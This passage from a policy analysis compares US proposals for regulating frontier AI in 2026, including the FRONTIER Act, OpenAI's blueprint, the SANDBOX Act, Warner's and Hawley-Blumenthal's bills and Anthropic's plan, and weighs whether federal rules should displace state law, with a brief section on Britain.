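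OpenAI's main addition is a compulsory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the expertise to do it. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch. It would have to finish by a deadline, and if it ran out of time or staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an annotated edition for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this makes the testing requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity. It would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, for example if several companies finished models in the same month. She suggests either giving CAISI more money or allowing it a limited extension when it misses a deadline.

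Khan estimates that the Obernolte-Trahan draft implied funding of about $100 million a year. She expects salaries to be a bigger problem than computing power, because running tests is fairly cheap but the people who can design them are in demand at AI companies. Officials would also need clearances and secure computers to use classified information in the tests.

Even an evaluation finished on time would inform a developer but could not stop it from launching. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could still be liable for severe harm. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for catastrophic ones, since neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a biological attack.

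### Waivers and equivalent standards

A trade can also free developers from rules unrelated to frontier models. Cruz's SANDBOX Act, released in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers from certain federal regulations. The government could grant these waivers for two years at a time, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

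An applicant for a waiver would have to describe foreseeable risks to health and safety, the economy and consumers, and would have to report incidents publicly. It would remain liable for any harm it caused. Agencies would have 90 days to review an application. If an agency neither decided nor asked for more time, the White House science office could presume that the agency had no objection, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*.

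Like OpenAI's testing deadline, this rule favours the company when the government is slow. It is easier to defend for a small experiment with a new product than for a model that could help someone build a weapon. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Common Dreams that the bill, which has not become law, "removes much-needed oversight".

SB 53 already contains a more cautious form of relief. Once California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal incident-reporting standard as equivalent, a developer can comply with California's reporting rules by telling the office that it intends to follow that standard and then following it. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53.

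This clause covers only incident reporting, so California would still require a safety framework and transparency reports from the developer. The state also keeps control because the office decides whether a federal standard is good enough and must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would be a natural candidate for designation if Congress passed that rule without displacing state law. Passing the whole bill might displace California's reporting rules, leaving the state none to waive.

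| Proposal | Who is covered | Duties | Can the government block a release? | Relief | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Incident reports, disclosure, audits | Yes, by emergency order | No state rules on the same subjects | In House committees |
| Cruz-Klobuchar-Thune draft | Text not released | Proof of reasonable precautions | Yes, on unpublished terms | Overrides state AI laws | Stalled in September |
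| OpenAI's blueprint | Makers of the most capable models | CAISI testing, incident reports, audits | No | Overrides state frontier-safety laws | Company proposal |
| SANDBOX Act | AI companies that apply | Risk descriptions, public incident reports | No new power | Two-year waivers of federal rules | Not passed |
| SB 53's equivalence clause | Frontier developers | Incident reports under a designated federal standard | No | Replaces California's reporting rules | In force, but needs a designation |

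### Is displacing state law a fair price?

Supporters mainly want one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasts its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement archived by Capitol Releases. State reporting deadlines already differ, and a fourth state could define an incident differently. A national law could also grant powers that states lack, such as access to classified intelligence about threats.

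California, New York and Illinois have copied one another's laws so closely that Davis Wright Tremaine considers the result a national standard in effect. A developer can meet all three states' deadlines by following the shortest. The patchwork is therefore less of a burden than the word implies, and the argument for legal certainty applies more to what other states might do later than to the costs companies face now.

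Opponents fear that Congress will replace working protections with weaker ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a limit on state AI regulation from a tax bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Several Democrats have since proposed repealing President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, according to a release archived by Capitol Releases.

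On 16 September 2026, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media made a similar case in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition asks Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. It also wants the government, not companies, to write the safety standards.

States can respond to new dangers faster than Congress usually does. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to extend its law to models still in testing. Under the FRONTIER Act, California probably could not make that change, so any gap in the federal definition would remain until Congress or the Commerce Department fixed it.

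Khan warns of a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones. Congress can override state laws in a day, but officials may need years to build the testing methods and train the assessors a federal system needs. She points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A fairer trade would end each state duty only when its federal equivalent was operating.

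Whether a trade would favour large firms is less clear. Small developers gain more from a single rulebook because they can't afford lawyers in every state. But Khan compares audits and testing to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete with the leaders. Any benefit therefore depends on where the threshold is and who pays. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by reserving its most expensive duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion.

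Large developers may gain most from influence over a law's details. Even a strict law could require little of them if they in effect choose the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, but wants it to publish the methods, have outsiders check them and make the final decisions itself.

### Duties without a trade

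Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed making the government's early access to models compulsory. His Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, would require developers to give the NSA access at least 21 days before a model goes on the market. The bill would not require developers to get the NSA's approval or fix what the agency finds, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

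PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and details of how it runs. The NSA could then test the model on its own computers without relying on the developer, but anyone who broke into the NSA's systems could steal the whole model. The bill would also create a public registry of frontier models and databases of incidents. Developers that did not comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

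Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, not by the computing power used to train it. The definition covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. It would include a small but dangerous model that the state laws miss. However, a developer might not know that the law applied until it had tested the finished model.

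Trahan would rather have a civilian agency in charge. She told Nolan that AI governance should be where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". The Commerce Department would run the FRONTIER Act's system, but it was secretive in June despite being a civilian department.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make safety reviews mandatory. He sought unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Cruz objected. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. President Trump and six AI companies also signed their voluntary accord on 29 September.

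One objection is little evidence of how many senators oppose a bill. Two weeks earlier, the Senate had also failed to pass Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (S. 2938), which would give the Energy Department 90 days to start compulsory testing of high-end AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Fines for not complying would start at $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders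 in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

A House Republican's June 2026 bill would impose only the reporting duty. It would require developers of advanced AI to tell the federal government about serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Reporting would be easier to carry out than compulsory testing, because officials could receive reports before they had any way to evaluate a model.

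Other Democrats and their allies want to go much further. Gold reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna wanted the government to certify new models and proposed criminal penalties for companies.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has supported giving the government power to block releases since before its own models were restricted. Khan notes that it published a framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint and two days before Lutnick's order. The framework proposed tests modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed them.

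In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls on Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to place evaluators inside the leading companies. His proposal would also let the government block risky training before it produces a dangerous model. He opposes a general pause, but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

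The waiting period addresses risks from internal use, which a release review can miss. A company can use a new model to speed up its own research for months without selling it. The FRONTIER Act would require summaries of these risks, and an emergency order could stop the internal use, but the Act has no automatic delay.

Axios reported that David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic could afford such rules more easily than a smaller competitor could. But Anthropic would probably also be among the first companies affected by a power to block risky training, since it makes some of the strongest models, and it has already lost access to two products under a government order.

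| Proposal | Who is covered | What developers must do | Can the government block a release? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | Makers of models with dangerous capabilities | Give the NSA the model 21 days before release | No | Introduced |
| Warner's Risk Management and Security Act | AI developers | Undergo safety reviews | Not clear from public accounts | Blocked on 29 September |
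| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Makers of high-end systems | Submit to Energy Department tests | Fines for not complying | Referred to committee in 2025 |
| Amodei's November plan | Leading developers | Assess risks and accept outside tests and resident evaluators | Could block risky training | Company leader's proposal |

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and expects hearings and subpoenas. Committees could use them to get documents about the June order that the Commerce Department has not published.

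Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship and much of his control over which AI bills advance. He could still object to unanimous consent, but Democratic leaders could schedule a normal vote, which usually needs 60 of the 100 senators.

The new majority should make duties without a trade more likely, and it gives Democrats more reason to demand a lot in return for displacing state laws. A trade is still possible, since Trahan and Peters are Democrats. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong legislation had become much more likely. But any bill would still need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and his administration has so far preferred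 voluntary commitments.

### Britain

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, covers incident reporting, pre-release evidence about models and a power to stop them.

A legal duty to provide evidence before release would matter particularly in Britain, where the AI Security Institute tests many of the strongest models but depends on developers' cooperation. For a time, the US government asked American companies to withhold unreleased models from the institute. A British law could make evidence a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not force a company to launch there, and a developer might respond by releasing its model there later than elsewhere.

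The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its reply may not come until January. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

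The compact would address the committee's interest in reporting, but the government's outline does not mention a power to stop a model. An international agreement could bring in the countries where most frontier developers are based, which a British statute can't do. But it will take time to negotiate, and until Parliament passes a law, Britain will depend on developers to share their models voluntarily.
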